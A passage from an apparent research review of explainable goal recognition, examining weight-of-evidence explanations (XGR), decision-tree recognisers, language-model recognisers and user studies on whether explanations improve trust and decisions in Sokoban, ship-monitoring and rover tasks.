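Research on self-driving cars has tested which explanations people like on a larger scale. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of a blue car in traffic and told them where it was going. In one, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians. For each animation, participants answered four questions in their own words:

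- what the car did
- why it did that and not something else to reach its goal
- how its surroundings influenced it
- what would have to change for it to act differently

Another 382 people rated the 986 answers to the last three questions. The more an explanation seemed to them to refer to the car's goals or intentions, the better they thought it was. This predicted their ratings better than references to other traffic or to the road layout did. Even when people were asked only to describe what the car did, 38 per cent of answers mentioned purpose, with phrases such as "waited to let" the pedestrians cross.

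Half of the people who wrote explanations believed that the car was driving itself, but this belief made no measurable difference to how purposeful or how good their explanations seemed. The result supports De Graaf and Malle's premise that people explain machines in human terms. It is weaker evidence about what people expect to read, because the rating questions described the car as self-driving for everyone. It also does not show that people think cars have minds. Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few studies of robots address that question.

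Readers gave slightly lower ratings to the answers about what would have to change. Those ratings may not apply to the counterfactual half of a recogniser's explanation, which uses a different kind of counterfactual. Gyevnar and colleagues asked for changes to the scene, as in "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped". A recogniser's counterfactual changes the goal, as in "it would have gone straight on if it had been heading for the park", so it still refers to purpose.

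The main result is harder to apply to goal recognition, because the people who wrote the explanations already knew the car's destination. The user of a recogniser doesn't know the agent's goal and is trying to decide whether the system has identified it correctly. "She put on her shoes in order to leave" may satisfy a carer more than "she put on her shoes", but it adds only the system's conclusion, which the carer needs to check.

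### Whether familiar explanations help people judge a recogniser

None of these studies tested whether an explanation helps someone judge if a recogniser is right. In the Sokoban and StarCraft studies, nobody had to make a decision after reading or hearing the explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues came closer by asking readers whether each explanation let them judge when to trust the car. Explanations that seemed to refer to purpose scored higher on this question too. But readers only reported their impressions, and the study did not test whether they could judge this correctly. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that such impressions can differ from performance, and leave open whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a car will do.

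As in the case of the driver bound for the school, an explanation of a wrong guess may look as good as an explanation of a right one. The Sokoban player who stands above a box may only be passing it on the way to another, but an observer who guesses goal 2 can still cite the player's position as evidence.

Researchers could use the Sokoban explanations to test this. Each came with the participant's ratings of the possible goals, so where the player's true goal is known, researchers could separate the explanations of right guesses from those of wrong ones. They could then show both kinds to new readers, along with the clips, and ask which guesses to accept. If the readers accepted right and wrong guesses equally often, a recogniser that explained itself in the same way would be easy to understand but would not help its users spot its mistakes.

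## How explanations of an inferred goal are computed

A program that explains a guess about someone's goal needs a rule for finding a telling action, which people pick out by judgement. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023) uses the weight of evidence as that rule. Its program, XGR, explains goals inferred by a separate recogniser, which supplies the observed actions, the goal or goals it ranks highest, the other candidate goals, and the posterior probability of every goal after each action. XGR can therefore explain the output of any recogniser that produces probabilities, but it has no access to how the recogniser calculated them.

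### Weight of evidence

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used this measure during the Second World War to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher. It starts from the odds of a hypothesis, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by a number called the Bayes factor, and the weight of evidence is the logarithm of that number. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey from 1985, gives two equivalent formulas:

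weight of evidence for H from E = log (odds of H after E ÷ odds of H before E)

weight of evidence for H from E = log (probability of E if H is true ÷ probability of E if H is false)

A positive weight favours the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference. Because the measure is a logarithm, weights can be added together.

Suppose that a care-home resident who gets up at night heads for the exit one time in 20, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose also that she is four times as likely to put on shoes when she means to leave as when she doesn't. Putting on shoes then has a weight of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. It raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. The exit is now more likely than before, but she is still probably going somewhere else.

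The weight leaves out how common each goal was to begin with. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) count this as an advantage in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, whose framework XGR extends. They argue that people often neglect base rates, so an explanation should show base rates and evidence separately. But some of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried their tool struggled with the idea of a prior probability. XGR avoids the problem by assuming that every goal was equally likely at the start, which would be a poor assumption for the resident.

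Pieces of evidence often overlap. If the resident puts on a coat after her shoes, the coat adds less than it would have added alone, since people who are going out tend to wear both. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, deals with this by weighing each piece in the light of the pieces already used:

weight of E₁ and E₂ together = weight of E₁ + weight of E₂ given E₁

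A repeated piece of evidence has a weight of zero, so no one counts it twice. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues keep this rule when they divide evidence into parts.

### Running totals in the grid example

Alshehri and colleagues illustrate XGR with an agent that moves one cell at a time across a 45-cell grid towards one of three goals. The recogniser is Mirroring, which compares route lengths. The agent's first four moves are on the best route to all three goals. The next three take it past the turning for goal 1. The eighth, up from cell 26 to cell 17, separates goal 2 from goal 3, and Mirroring then ranks goal 2 first.

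To answer "why goal 2?", XGR scores each observation and picks the one with the highest score. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of goal 2's probability to another goal's after that observation. After observation 7, for example, goal 2 has a probability of 0.40 and goal 1 has 0.20, so the score is ln(0.40/0.20) ≈ 0.69. The paper does not include the last column of this table, which is each score minus the previous one.

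| Observation | Move | Score for goal 2 over goal 1 | Added by this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right, from cell 23 to 24 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 6 | Right, from cell 24 to 25 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 7 | Right, from cell 25 to 26 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 8 | Up, from cell 26 to 17 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

XGR selects observation 8, so its explanation is that the agent moved up from cell 26 to cell 17. But each score is a running total that includes the weight of all earlier moves. Good's definition, which conditions each piece of evidence on the earlier ones, gives the figures in the last column. By that measure, observation 5 counts most against goal 1, and observation 8 counts least, accounting for less than a fifth of the 0.85.

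The error comes from omitting the log-odds from before the new evidence arrived, which the full formula subtracts. Alshehri and colleagues drop this term in the appendix to their longer paper because all the goals start out equally likely. Dropping it is correct for observation 5, the first to distinguish the two goals. By observation 6, the odds already favour goal 2, so the term is no longer zero.

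Observation 8 does matter against goal 3, with a weight of 0.18, because it is the only move that separates goals 2 and 3. An answer that followed Good's definition would therefore include two moves: the agent passed the turning for goal 1 at observation 5 and turned away from goal 3 at observation 8.

When a goal's lead grows with every move, the latest move has the highest total. This happened in one of the Sokoban scenarios, so XGR ranked the player's moves as answers to "why?" in reverse order, from the eighth back to the second. If an operator had asked "why?" after each move, XGR would always have answered with the move just made.

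Even the corrected figures depend on how the recogniser scores goals. Mirroring would produce the published scores if goal 1 were six steps from the start and each of the four moves made the trip two steps longer. Observation 5 gets the largest weight because Mirroring uses ratios, and two extra steps make more difference to a short trip than to a long one. A recogniser that lowered a goal's log-odds by a fixed amount per extra step would give all four moves the same weight.

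### Why-not answers and counterfactual actions

To answer "why not goal 1?", XGR picks the observation with the lowest score from the same list. This is observation 5, when the agent moved right from cell 23 and away from goal 1. For goal 3, it is observation 8. If the lead grows steadily, the lowest score belongs to the first move that distinguished the two goals, which is usually a sensible move to mention.

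The rule can fail if the agent turns back. Suppose the totals for goal 2 over goal 1 are 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.1, because the last move took the agent back towards goal 1. XGR would cite that move as the main reason for rejecting goal 1, although it is the only one of the three moves that favours goal 1.

XGR then works out the counterfactual action. It returns to the state just before the selected move, uses a planner to find the best route to the rejected goal, and takes the first step of that route. From cell 23, an agent heading for goal 1 would have moved up to cell 14. From cell 26, an agent heading for goal 3 would have moved right to cell 27. A template turns the result into a sentence: the agent moved right from cell 23 to cell 24, and it would have moved up to cell 14 if its goal had been goal 1.

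A counterfactual action would not always have ruled out the predicted goal. Alshehri and colleagues point out that an agent that moved right to cell 27 could still have reached goal 2 by a longer route. For the agent that turned back, the planner could return the move the agent actually made, which would give the operator a self-contradictory sentence.

### Computing cost and agreement with people

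Alshehri and colleagues timed XGR on eight standard sets of goal recognition problems. They write that explanations added between 0.2 and 45 per cent to Mirroring's running time, but the smallest increase in their results table is 1.52 per cent. In the set with the 45 per cent increase, explanations took only 0.215 seconds of the average 0.69 seconds per problem. XGR spent between 70 and almost 100 per cent of its time planning the counterfactual actions.

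Recognising the goal took much longer than explaining it. On the hardest set, each problem took 222 seconds on average, and the explanations accounted for only 9 of them. If a carer needed an alert within seconds, the delay would come mainly from recognition.

The three graduate students who annotated Sokoban scenarios mostly chose the same actions as XGR. The counterfactual actions they proposed fully matched XGR's in 11 of the 15 scenarios, so people often accept the moves that running totals favour. But an explanation can match what people would say even if it doesn't describe what changed the recogniser's probabilities.

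In the scenario where XGR ranked the moves from latest to earliest, the students chose the second and seventh moves to answer "why?", although XGR ranked the second move last. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that the students confused the "why" question with the "why not" question, which would fit their later preference for XGR's answers. The students may also have picked the second move because it was the first to reveal the player's plan, which is closer to what Good's definition measures. Scoring the same 15 scenarios by the weight that each move added would show which rule fits people's choices better.

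### Supporting and refuting markers

Alshehri and colleagues (2025) adapt XGR to evaluative AI, a form of decision support that gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The new version compares each goal with all the others combined, so it can produce evidence about any goal the user wants to consider. The published scores for the car in the navigation example are below, with the change since the previous observation in brackets. All scores are zero for the first two observations.

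| Observation | Supermarket | Petrol station | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 (+0.22) | 0.22 (+0.22) | −0.33 (−0.33) |
| 4 | 0.26 (+0.04) | 0.26 (+0.04) | −0.56 (−0.23) |
| 5 | 0.51 (+0.25) | 0.09 (−0.17) | −0.67 (−0.11) |
| 6 | 0.64 (+0.13) | −0.11 (−0.20) | −0.76 (−0.09) |

The supporting marker for a goal is the observation with the highest score. It is observation 6 for the supermarket and observation 4 for the petrol station. The refuting marker is the observation with the largest drop. It is observation 3 for the park, when the car turned right, and observation 6 for the petrol station, after the car had passed the turn-off.

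Alshehri and colleagues chose the largest drop because evidence against a goal accumulates as an agent moves away from it, so choosing the lowest score would simply select the latest action. Evidence in favour of a goal also accumulates, but for the supporting marker they kept the highest total. Choosing the largest rise instead would fix two poor choices of observation in the example. The program cites observation 4 in favour of the petrol station, although almost all of the 0.26 came from observation 3. For the supermarket, it cites observation 6, when the car merely drove on, although observation 5 added nearly twice as much.

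The printed formula for the largest drop also contains a slip, because it assigns each drop to the observation before the one that caused it. A program that followed it exactly would tell the operator that observation 2, when the car drove straight on, was the best evidence against the park, even though the park lay straight ahead. The paper's worked example correctly names observation 3.

### Impact and Critique explanations

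da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, take a different approach to choosing which actions to mention. Their example involves three planetary rovers that collect rock and soil from numbered locations. There are six possible missions, each with its own list of samples, and the recogniser has to infer the mission from ten observed actions. It gives mission 2 a probability of 23.7 per cent and mission 6 a probability of 22.5 per cent. Missions 1 and 4 follow with about 18 per cent each.

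An Impact explanation names the leading missions and the actions that did most to put them there. The program first estimates a range of uncertainty around the top probability, using how the probabilities varied over the ten observations. Mission 6 falls within the range for mission 2, so the explanation mentions both. The program then scores each action by how much it changed a mission's probability:

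contribution = (probability after the action − probability before it) × γⁿ

Here n is the number of actions observed since the action in question, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older actions count for less. With γ at 0.9, an action nine steps back keeps 39 per cent of its contribution. The program then groups actions with similar contributions and reports the group with the highest contributions, usually five actions or fewer. In the example, this group contains only the first rover's drive from location 5 to location 2.

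This method counts only the change each action causes, so it avoids XGR's running totals. But Good objected to using a change in probability as a measure of evidence. A rise from 50 to 75 per cent is the same size as a rise from 75 to 100 per cent, yet the first triples the odds and the second amounts to proof. A program that reports the largest change in probability may therefore omit the action that made a likely goal nearly certain. Discounting older actions also has a drawback, because the action that reveals an agent's goal may come early.

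A Critique explanation adds a check on the prediction. The program uses its own domain model, separate from the recogniser, to work out which mission requirements each action serves. It assumes that every action should advance at least one requirement of the rover's mission. The tenth action, a drive to location 3, helps the rover collect soil there or at location 7, but missions 2 and 6 need neither sample. All ten actions serve missions 1 and 4, which the recogniser ranked lower. The Critique explanation reports both facts, which contradict the recogniser's ranking.

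Such a warning could be more useful than anything XGR produces, although readers in the researchers' experiment mostly kept to the recogniser's prediction. It is more a second opinion than an explanation, because the domain evidence was not used to compute the probabilities. If the check is sound, there is a good case for building it into the recogniser so that users don't have to reconcile two answers. But it may not be sound for agents that waste effort. If a rover took a wrong turn, the Critique program would count that as evidence against the rover's true mission.

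### Recognisers that people can read directly

Planner-based recognisers such as Mirroring are fairly easy to inspect but slow to run. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) set out in *GRIT* to make a recogniser for self-driving cars that was both readable and fast enough to use in traffic.

When another vehicle approaches a junction, GRIT lists the exits the vehicle could legally take and scores each one with a decision tree, a branching series of questions learned from recordings of traffic. The questions concern details such as whether the vehicle is in the correct lane for that exit, its speed and its distance from oncoming traffic. The score starts at 0.5, and each answer multiplies it by a weight. If being in the correct lane multiplied the score by 1.6 and a low speed multiplied it by 0.5, the score would go from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.4. GRIT combines the final score with how often vehicles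 choose that exit to get a posterior probability.

An explanation can list the answers along the path and their weights. It is faithful because the score was computed from those weights. Each weight also shows the effect of one answer given the answers before it, which avoids the problem in XGR of crediting observation 8 with the effect of the other observations. However, the trees have an average depth of about six, so a complete explanation may contain six factors, and someone still has to choose which ones to give a busy reader.

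Brewitt and colleagues also translated the trees into logical formulas, which let a program called a solver check statements about every possible input. They could verify, for example, that an exit's probability stays above a chosen threshold whenever the vehicle is in the correct lane for it. When a statement is false, the solver produces a counterexample, which helps engineers find the fault. Explaining individual predictions can't provide this guarantee, because it may miss dangerous cases that nobody has seen yet.

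In tests on recordings from three junctions and a roundabout, a neural network was the most accurate recogniser overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two of the junctions and slightly less accurate at the other junction and the roundabout. A planner-based recogniser did worse than both and was too slow for real-time use. Some of its errors occurred because its planner found no route to the exit the driver took, so it gave that exit a probability of zero. At one junction this happened in about 10 per cent of the samples.

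So GRIT lost little accuracy on this task by being readable. But people chose its questions in advance, and it started from tidy data about positions, speeds and lanes, which a care home's cameras would not provide.

### Language models that explain after scoring

Language models, by contrast, can produce a fluent explanation for any answer. Gusmão and colleagues published the first systematic test of such models as goal recognisers in May 2026. They gave four models written planning problems from four domains, with no examples to learn from, and compared them with a landmark-based recogniser. The table shows the percentage of problems in which each system ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

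| Recogniser | 10% of actions visible | All actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based | 44.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS's lead when few actions were visible is partly due to naming more goals. It named almost five per problem on average, against 1.3 for the landmark method, and a smaller share of the goals it named were correct. Seeing ten times as many actions made almost no difference to GPT-4o's results. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of the domain and failed to use new evidence.

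These accuracy figures are already dated, because stronger models have come out since the researchers tested GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The problems with the rationales may persist in newer models, because they partly reflect the prompt, which asked for the scores before the reasoning.

The researchers looked closely at examples from a domain in which the agent stacks lettered blocks, and found several kinds of fault:

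- GPT-4o contradicted its own scores. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned the relevant block, although several did. In another it justified a wrong answer by citing two blocks that appeared nowhere in the observed actions.
- GPT-5.4 reasoned better about gaps in the observations, but it sometimes committed to one goal too early. Once it worked out a completely wrong stack of ten blocks even though it could see every action.
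- GPT-OSS treated similar problems inconsistently. When missing actions made a sequence look impossible, it ignored the difficulty in one problem and gave every goal the same score in another.
- Qwen often returned nothing at all, and once chose a goal that was not on the list.

All four models also tended to overlook goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first one. A rationale about blocks would not reveal this bias. An operator could read a plausible account of why the resident is heading for the exit, even though "exit" scored highly partly because it was at the top of the list.

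The length of the models' output suggests another gap between the rationale and the process. With all actions visible, GPT-OSS generated about 7,800 tokens (words or fragments of words) per problem, GPT-5.4 about 1,100 and GPT-4o about 900. The required answer was short, so most of GPT-OSS's output was probably reasoning generated before the scores. If so, the rationale at the end was a separate text, which need not match the reasoning that led to the scores. The longer reasoning may also be why GPT-OSS, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4. More text did not guarantee success, however, as Qwen produced about 18,000 tokens per problem.

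Gusmão and colleagues propose asking the model for its reasoning first and having it update a description of the agent's world after every action. An engineer could then check that description step by step, which a rationale written afterwards doesn't allow. The researchers have not yet tested whether either change improves the scores.

### Wrong maps and missing goals

Suppose roadworks have closed the turn-off to the petrol station, but the recogniser's map doesn't show this. A driver who wants petrol has to go past the turn-off to find another way in. Mirroring then lowers the probability of the petrol station, and XGR's explanation is based on the moment when the car drove past. The counterfactual action compounds the error, because the planner that produces "it would have turned off if it had been going to the petrol station" uses the same outdated map.

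Someone who knows about the roadworks could spot the mistake, but no one else could tell from the weights, which would be the same if the road were open. A Critique explanation might reveal the error, but only if its separate domain model included the closure.

A goal missing from the recogniser's list is harder to detect, because XGR has no way to add it. Good described weights of evidence as mainly a way to choose between two hypotheses, but he wrote that one can still introduce another. For example, even if the evidence strongly favours guilt over innocence, one can consider whether someone has framed the accused.

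The weights depend on that list. With the invented distances from the first version of the car example, the evidence for the supermarket after six blocks has a weight of 0.54 against the petrol station and the park. Adding the school just beyond the supermarket to the list reduces the weight to 0.33, although the car's route is the same. The evidence for the supermarket against the school alone has a weight of zero. An operator who sees only the original list would have no reason to suspect that the evidence is so weak.

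The recogniser's raw scores can sometimes help detect a goal that is missing from its list. GRIT's successor also relies on a fixed set of goal types, and *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) suggests declaring the goal "unknown" when every goal on the list has a low likelihood. This requires the scores from before the recogniser turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, which XGR does not receive. The warning would work for a car that drove away from all three destinations, but not for the driver bound for the school, whose route fits the supermarket perfectly until the car fails to stop there.

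## Experiments that explain the recogniser's answer

How much these flaws matter depends on what people do with the explanations. Alshehri and colleagues tested XGR on people twice. The first test used the Sokoban puzzle. In the second, participants judged where a ship was going and whether the coastguard should stop it.

### Prediction and trust in Sokoban

For the Sokoban experiment, Alshehri and colleagues recruited 70 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 65 after excluding those who weren't paying attention. Each participant watched six ten-second clips of a player pushing boxes, saw which goal the recogniser predicted, and then said which goal they thought the player was pursuing. Of the 65 participants, 32 also saw XGR's answers to "why?" and "why not?" on an annotated picture of the clip's last frame, while the other 33 saw the prediction without an explanation. Participants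 gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong one. At the end, they rated their trust in the recogniser on the four usual statements.

People who saw explanations predicted the player's goal better than those who did not (p = 0.03). If explanations had no effect, there would be a 3% chance of a difference at least this large, which is below the conventional 5% threshold for significance. With groups of this size, a p-value of 0.03 corresponds to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation.

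The explanation group also rated the recogniser as more reliable (p = 0.03) and safer to rely on (p = 0.02). Ratings of confidence (p = 0.10) and predictability (p = 0.18) did not differ significantly, although the journal paper calls both differences "marginally significant". In a 2023 preprint of the same study, Alshehri and colleagues described almost identical figures for these two ratings as "no difference", which is the better description.

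| | 2023 preprint | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 65 |
| Goal prediction | p = 0.05 | p = 0.03 |
| Confident | p = 0.12 | p = 0.10 |
| Predictable | p = 0.18 | p = 0.18 |
| Reliable | p = 0.04 | p = 0.03 |
| Safe | p = 0.02 | p = 0.02 |

The abstract that Alshehri and colleagues published at a planning conference in 2023 gives a third figure for the number of participants, 40. According to the preprint, the researchers excluded 22 people who finished in under two minutes, so different exclusion rules may explain some of the discrepancy. The average satisfaction ratings are the same to two decimal places in the preprint and the journal paper, even though the explanation group grew from 30 people to 32. None of this reverses the findings, but adding or removing a few participants can move p-values this close to 0.05 across that threshold.

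The trust results are also fragile because the researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The Holm correction, which they used for other comparisons in their ship experiment, would multiply the smallest of the four p-values by four, giving 0.08, so none of the four ratings would differ significantly. The correction is strict when ratings tend to move together, as these probably do, but the evidence that explanations raised trust in Sokoban is still weaker than "significant" suggests.

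Alshehri and colleagues tested whether a better understanding of the recogniser fosters trust and concluded that it does, but their experiment couldn't show this. The group with explanations scored higher on prediction and on two of the trust ratings, but the explanations could have improved prediction and trust separately. A machine that gives reasons may seem more competent, even to someone who doesn't follow them. To support their conclusion, the researchers would at least have had to check whether the participants who predicted best also trusted the recogniser most.

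The prediction score may not have measured understanding either. Participants could see the recogniser's answer, so anyone who copied it would have scored well whenever it was right. The preprint also reports that the explanation group departed less from the recogniser's answers. The explanations may therefore have helped people work out the player's goal, or persuaded them to go along with a recogniser that was usually right. The researchers don't report how often it was wrong, so it's also unclear whether the extra trust was deserved.

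### The ship-monitoring task

In the second experiment, participants took the role of someone at a control centre that watches for illegal fishing. Their screen showed a sea with prohibited areas, where conservation rules forbid fishing, and surveillance areas, where vessels must report their position and activities. A vessel fishing illegally might enter a prohibited area, steer around a surveillance area, or switch off its signal. But signals also drop out because of bad weather or weak coverage, so a lost signal doesn't prove that a vessel is fishing illegally.

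In a typical scenario, a still image showed a vessel's path so far as a blue line, along with three ports it might be heading for. Participants rated how likely each port was from 0 to 10, then used the same scale to rate whether the coastguard needed to intercept the vessel. The researchers told them that illegal activity becomes much more likely when several signs point to it at once. One scenario contained two vessels, and participants described a "vessel B" that changed speed and lost its signal for 30 minutes near a prohibited area. Some thought this looked like deliberate concealment and wanted the vessel intercepted.

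Alshehri and colleagues recruited 290 people on Prolific, another marketplace for paid online studies, and kept 280. They assigned them at random to four conditions:

- No recogniser (70 people). Participants saw only the map and the vessel's path.
- Recogniser alone (69). They also saw how likely the recogniser considered each port, and how likely it was that the vessel meant to enter a prohibited area, avoid surveillance or conceal its activities.
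- Key evidence (72). They also saw the observed actions that XGR selected as the reasons for and against each goal.
- Key evidence with counterfactuals (69). They were also told what the vessel would have done if it had been pursuing another goal.

Everyone completed three training scenarios and then eight real ones. They earned 8 dollars, plus up to 3 more for good performance.

The condition without a recogniser is the most valuable part of this design because it can show whether people would have been better off with no system at all. Many experiments lack this condition and only compare an explained system with an unexplained one.

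### Where the ship was going

On the destination question, participants who saw the recogniser's output without an explanation made significantly worse judgements, measured by the Brier score, than participants who had only the map (p = 0.002).

This can easily happen if the recogniser is often wrong. Suppose people working alone pick the right port 70 per cent of the time, and the recogniser is right 50 per cent of the time. If they follow it in half the cases, chosen at random, their accuracy falls to 60 per cent. Alshehri and colleagues don't report how often this recogniser was wrong. They suggest that it made people less likely to reject its right answers but more likely to accept its wrong ones. But their reliance tests cover only the three conditions with a recogniser. A fair test would have checked whether people without the recogniser made fewer mistakes on the cases it got wrong.

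Participants whose explanations included both key evidence and counterfactuals judged destinations much better than those with the recogniser alone (p < 0.001). They also did better than people with no recogniser, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.1). A larger study might confirm a small benefit. The experiment shows that explanations can help people whom the recogniser would otherwise mislead, but it remains uncertain whether the recogniser and its explanations together are better than a map.

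The reliance scores show that the improvement came from people rejecting good advice less often. When the recogniser was right, people made fewer wrong decisions with the fullest explanation than with the recogniser alone or with key evidence (p < 0.001 for both).

Participants did not become clearly better at rejecting bad advice. Key evidence alone appears to have increased overreliance compared with the recogniser alone (p = 0.02). Adding counterfactuals reduced it again (p = 0.03), but the researchers report no significant difference between this fullest explanation and no explanation. They still count the result as a success for the fullest explanation, though the comparison supports only the narrower claim that counterfactuals reversed the increase caused by key evidence. The overreliance score also counts every wrong decision in cases with bad advice, so some of the changes may be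 unrelated to copying the recogniser.

One possible reason key evidence makes things worse is that it supports the recogniser's conclusion, so a reader who sees a true statement about the ship's course may also accept the predicted port. A counterfactual at least makes the reader picture a different route to a different port. This explanation is speculative, but *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports the same pattern in a different task. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise was appropriate, with help from an AI system. Written reasons made them more likely to accept the system's correct answers but less likely to reject its incorrect ones.

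### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

da Silva Ferreira and colleagues got a similarly lopsided result when they tested their explanations of the rovers' missions. They obtained 141 valid responses. Each participant saw one scenario where the recogniser's two top missions were both right, one where only one was right, and one where both were wrong. Participants rated each mission's likelihood from 1 to 7, first unaided, then after seeing the recogniser's prediction, and again after reading an explanation.

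Impact explanations, which name the actions that counted most towards the predicted missions, had no significant effect on any measure of accuracy. Critique explanations, which add a check against the missions' requirements, helped when the recogniser was right. Among people who saw only this kind, the average rating for the correct missions rose from 5.09 to 5.56. When the recogniser was wrong, the average rating for the correct missions stayed at 4.23, although the explanation showed that the observed actions didn't fit the predicted missions. Ratings for incorrect missions didn't change significantly in any scenario.

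People who saw both kinds of explanation side by side preferred the Critique version in almost every respect, including how well it helped them judge when to trust the system. Yet that version had not helped them reject a wrong prediction. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations unless researchers also measure performance.

In the ship experiment, too, a designer who chose between the two kinds of explanation by satisfaction ratings would not have learned that one seemed to increase overreliance and the other didn't. Alshehri and colleagues write that users preferred counterfactual explanations, but participants' satisfaction with the two kinds did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. Average ratings ran from 64 to 69 out of 100 for key evidence and from 68 to 74 for the fuller version.

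Explanations sometimes help people catch a system's mistakes. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) includes an experiment in which 861 non-experts used an AI system to check products for defects. Those who received explanations overruled 79.1 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 65.8 per cent for those who didn't. They also followed slightly more of its correct predictions, 95.2 per cent compared with 92.9. The most likely reason explanations helped here is that a person can look at a product and see whether the defect is there. Participants in the ship experiment could confirm that the vessel had turned north, but not that it had done so to reach a particular port.

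One participant noticed that the recogniser was wrong about something visible on the map. It had given a 100 per cent probability that a vessel had invaded a prohibited area, but the participant objected that the vessel was avoiding the area and did not need intercepting. Participants who received explanations mentioned evidence against alternative goals more often when they justified their decisions, but the researchers don't report whether those who did so made better decisions.

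### Whether to send the coastguard

A control centre that guesses the wrong port can correct the guess as the ship moves, but a wrong decision about whether to intercept has consequences. Sending a patrol boat after an innocent vessel makes the boat unavailable elsewhere, and sending nobody may let an illegal catch reach the market.

The four conditions were practically indistinguishable on this decision (p = 0.98). Participants with the recogniser and the fullest explanation did no better than those with the recogniser alone, and neither group did better than those with only the map. This result doesn't prove that the effect is exactly zero, but the groups differed less than they usually would by chance alone. The three groups with a recogniser also showed no significant difference in overreliance (p = 0.35) or underreliance (p = 0.50).

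Trust rose all the same. The table shows the p-values for each comparison between the three groups that rated the recogniser.

| Rating | Key evidence vs recogniser alone | Fullest explanation vs recogniser alone | Fullest explanation vs key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.00 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Predictable | 1.00 | 0.03 | < 0.01 |
| Reliable | 0.25 | < 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Safe | 0.55 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |

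People who received the fullest explanation trusted the recogniser more on all four ratings than people who received no explanation. Explanations that gave only the key evidence did not raise any of the four ratings. These findings are stronger evidence than the Sokoban result, and they come from a more realistic task.

It is also the clearest case so far of explanations raising trust without a matching improvement in decisions. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, so the ratings also cover the destination question, where the fullest explanation had made the recogniser more useful. Some of the extra trust may therefore have been justified. But an officer who trusts a system because it explained a ship's destination well is likely to trust it about interception too, where the explanations had not improved participants' judgement. In the journal abstract, Alshehri and colleagues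 write that XGR "significantly enhances user understanding, trust, and decision-making". The claim about decisions holds only for the destination question, and only in comparison with a recogniser that gave no explanation.

The researchers had expected explanations to speed people up, but both groups given explanations took significantly longer than both groups without them (p < 0.001). Neither showing the recogniser's output alone nor adding counterfactuals to the key evidence significantly increased the time taken.

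People who spent longer on a scenario tended to judge it slightly better, but the extra time could explain only a little of the improvement on destinations. The strongest correlation between time and accuracy in any condition was −0.18, so time accounted for at most about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. Counterfactuals also reduced underreliance compared with key evidence, even though the two groups took similar amounts of time.

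### Why the explanations didn't help with interception

Alshehri and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the null result. Participants may have had too much information to combine, and so relied on the recogniser's prediction without checking it. Some may have lost interest, since a few finished very quickly. The explanations may also not have suited the decision.

They cite *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) for the point about overload. The paper treats the use of an explanation as a trade-off between effort and reward, and its experiments only partly support the point. When the researchers made the task harder, people used the explanations more, and overreliance fell compared with seeing the prediction alone. Overreliance rose when the explanations became harder to understand. So a difficult decision about interception should have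 given XGR's explanations more chance to help, unless they were too hard to understand.

The overload account also does not easily explain why the group with no recogniser scored about the same as the others. If the people who had the recogniser had given up and copied it, their scores would have depended on its accuracy. They could have matched the unaided group only by coincidence, if the recogniser was about as accurate as unaided people.

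Loss of interest can't be the only cause, because explanations made a large difference when the same participants answered the destination question about the same images. They may have been tired by the second question. A larger bonus for good answers might have helped, as the 2022 experiments on effort also found that this reduced overreliance.

The results better fit the suggestion that the explanations didn't suit the decision. XGR explains one inferred goal at a time, but people deciding whether to intercept must combine several. Suppose the recogniser gives a 60 per cent probability that a vessel means to enter a prohibited area, 50 per cent that it is avoiding surveillance, and 50 per cent that it is concealing its activities. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 90 per cent, and the chance that all three are true is 15 per cent. A participant could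 defend sending the coastguard or not sending it, depending on which of these figures seemed relevant, and an explanation of why the first probability is 60 per cent doesn't show which one to use.

The explanation also doesn't show how sure one should be before sending a boat, which depends on how bad it would be to miss an illegal vessel compared with stopping an innocent one. The participants faced neither consequence, and the Brier score weights both kinds of mistake equally. To test this account, researchers could give everyone the same rule for combining the probabilities and the same threshold for acting, then see whether explanations made a difference.

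The explanations may also have helped in some scenarios and done harm in others, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. Alshehri and colleagues report interception results for each scenario in their later experiment with ships. The best way of presenting the evidence varied between scenarios, and the variation did not follow the researchers' division into simple and complex ones. A similar breakdown of the earlier study's eight scenarios would show whether p = 0.98 reflects no effect or a mixture of opposite effects.

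### What paid participants and still images can show

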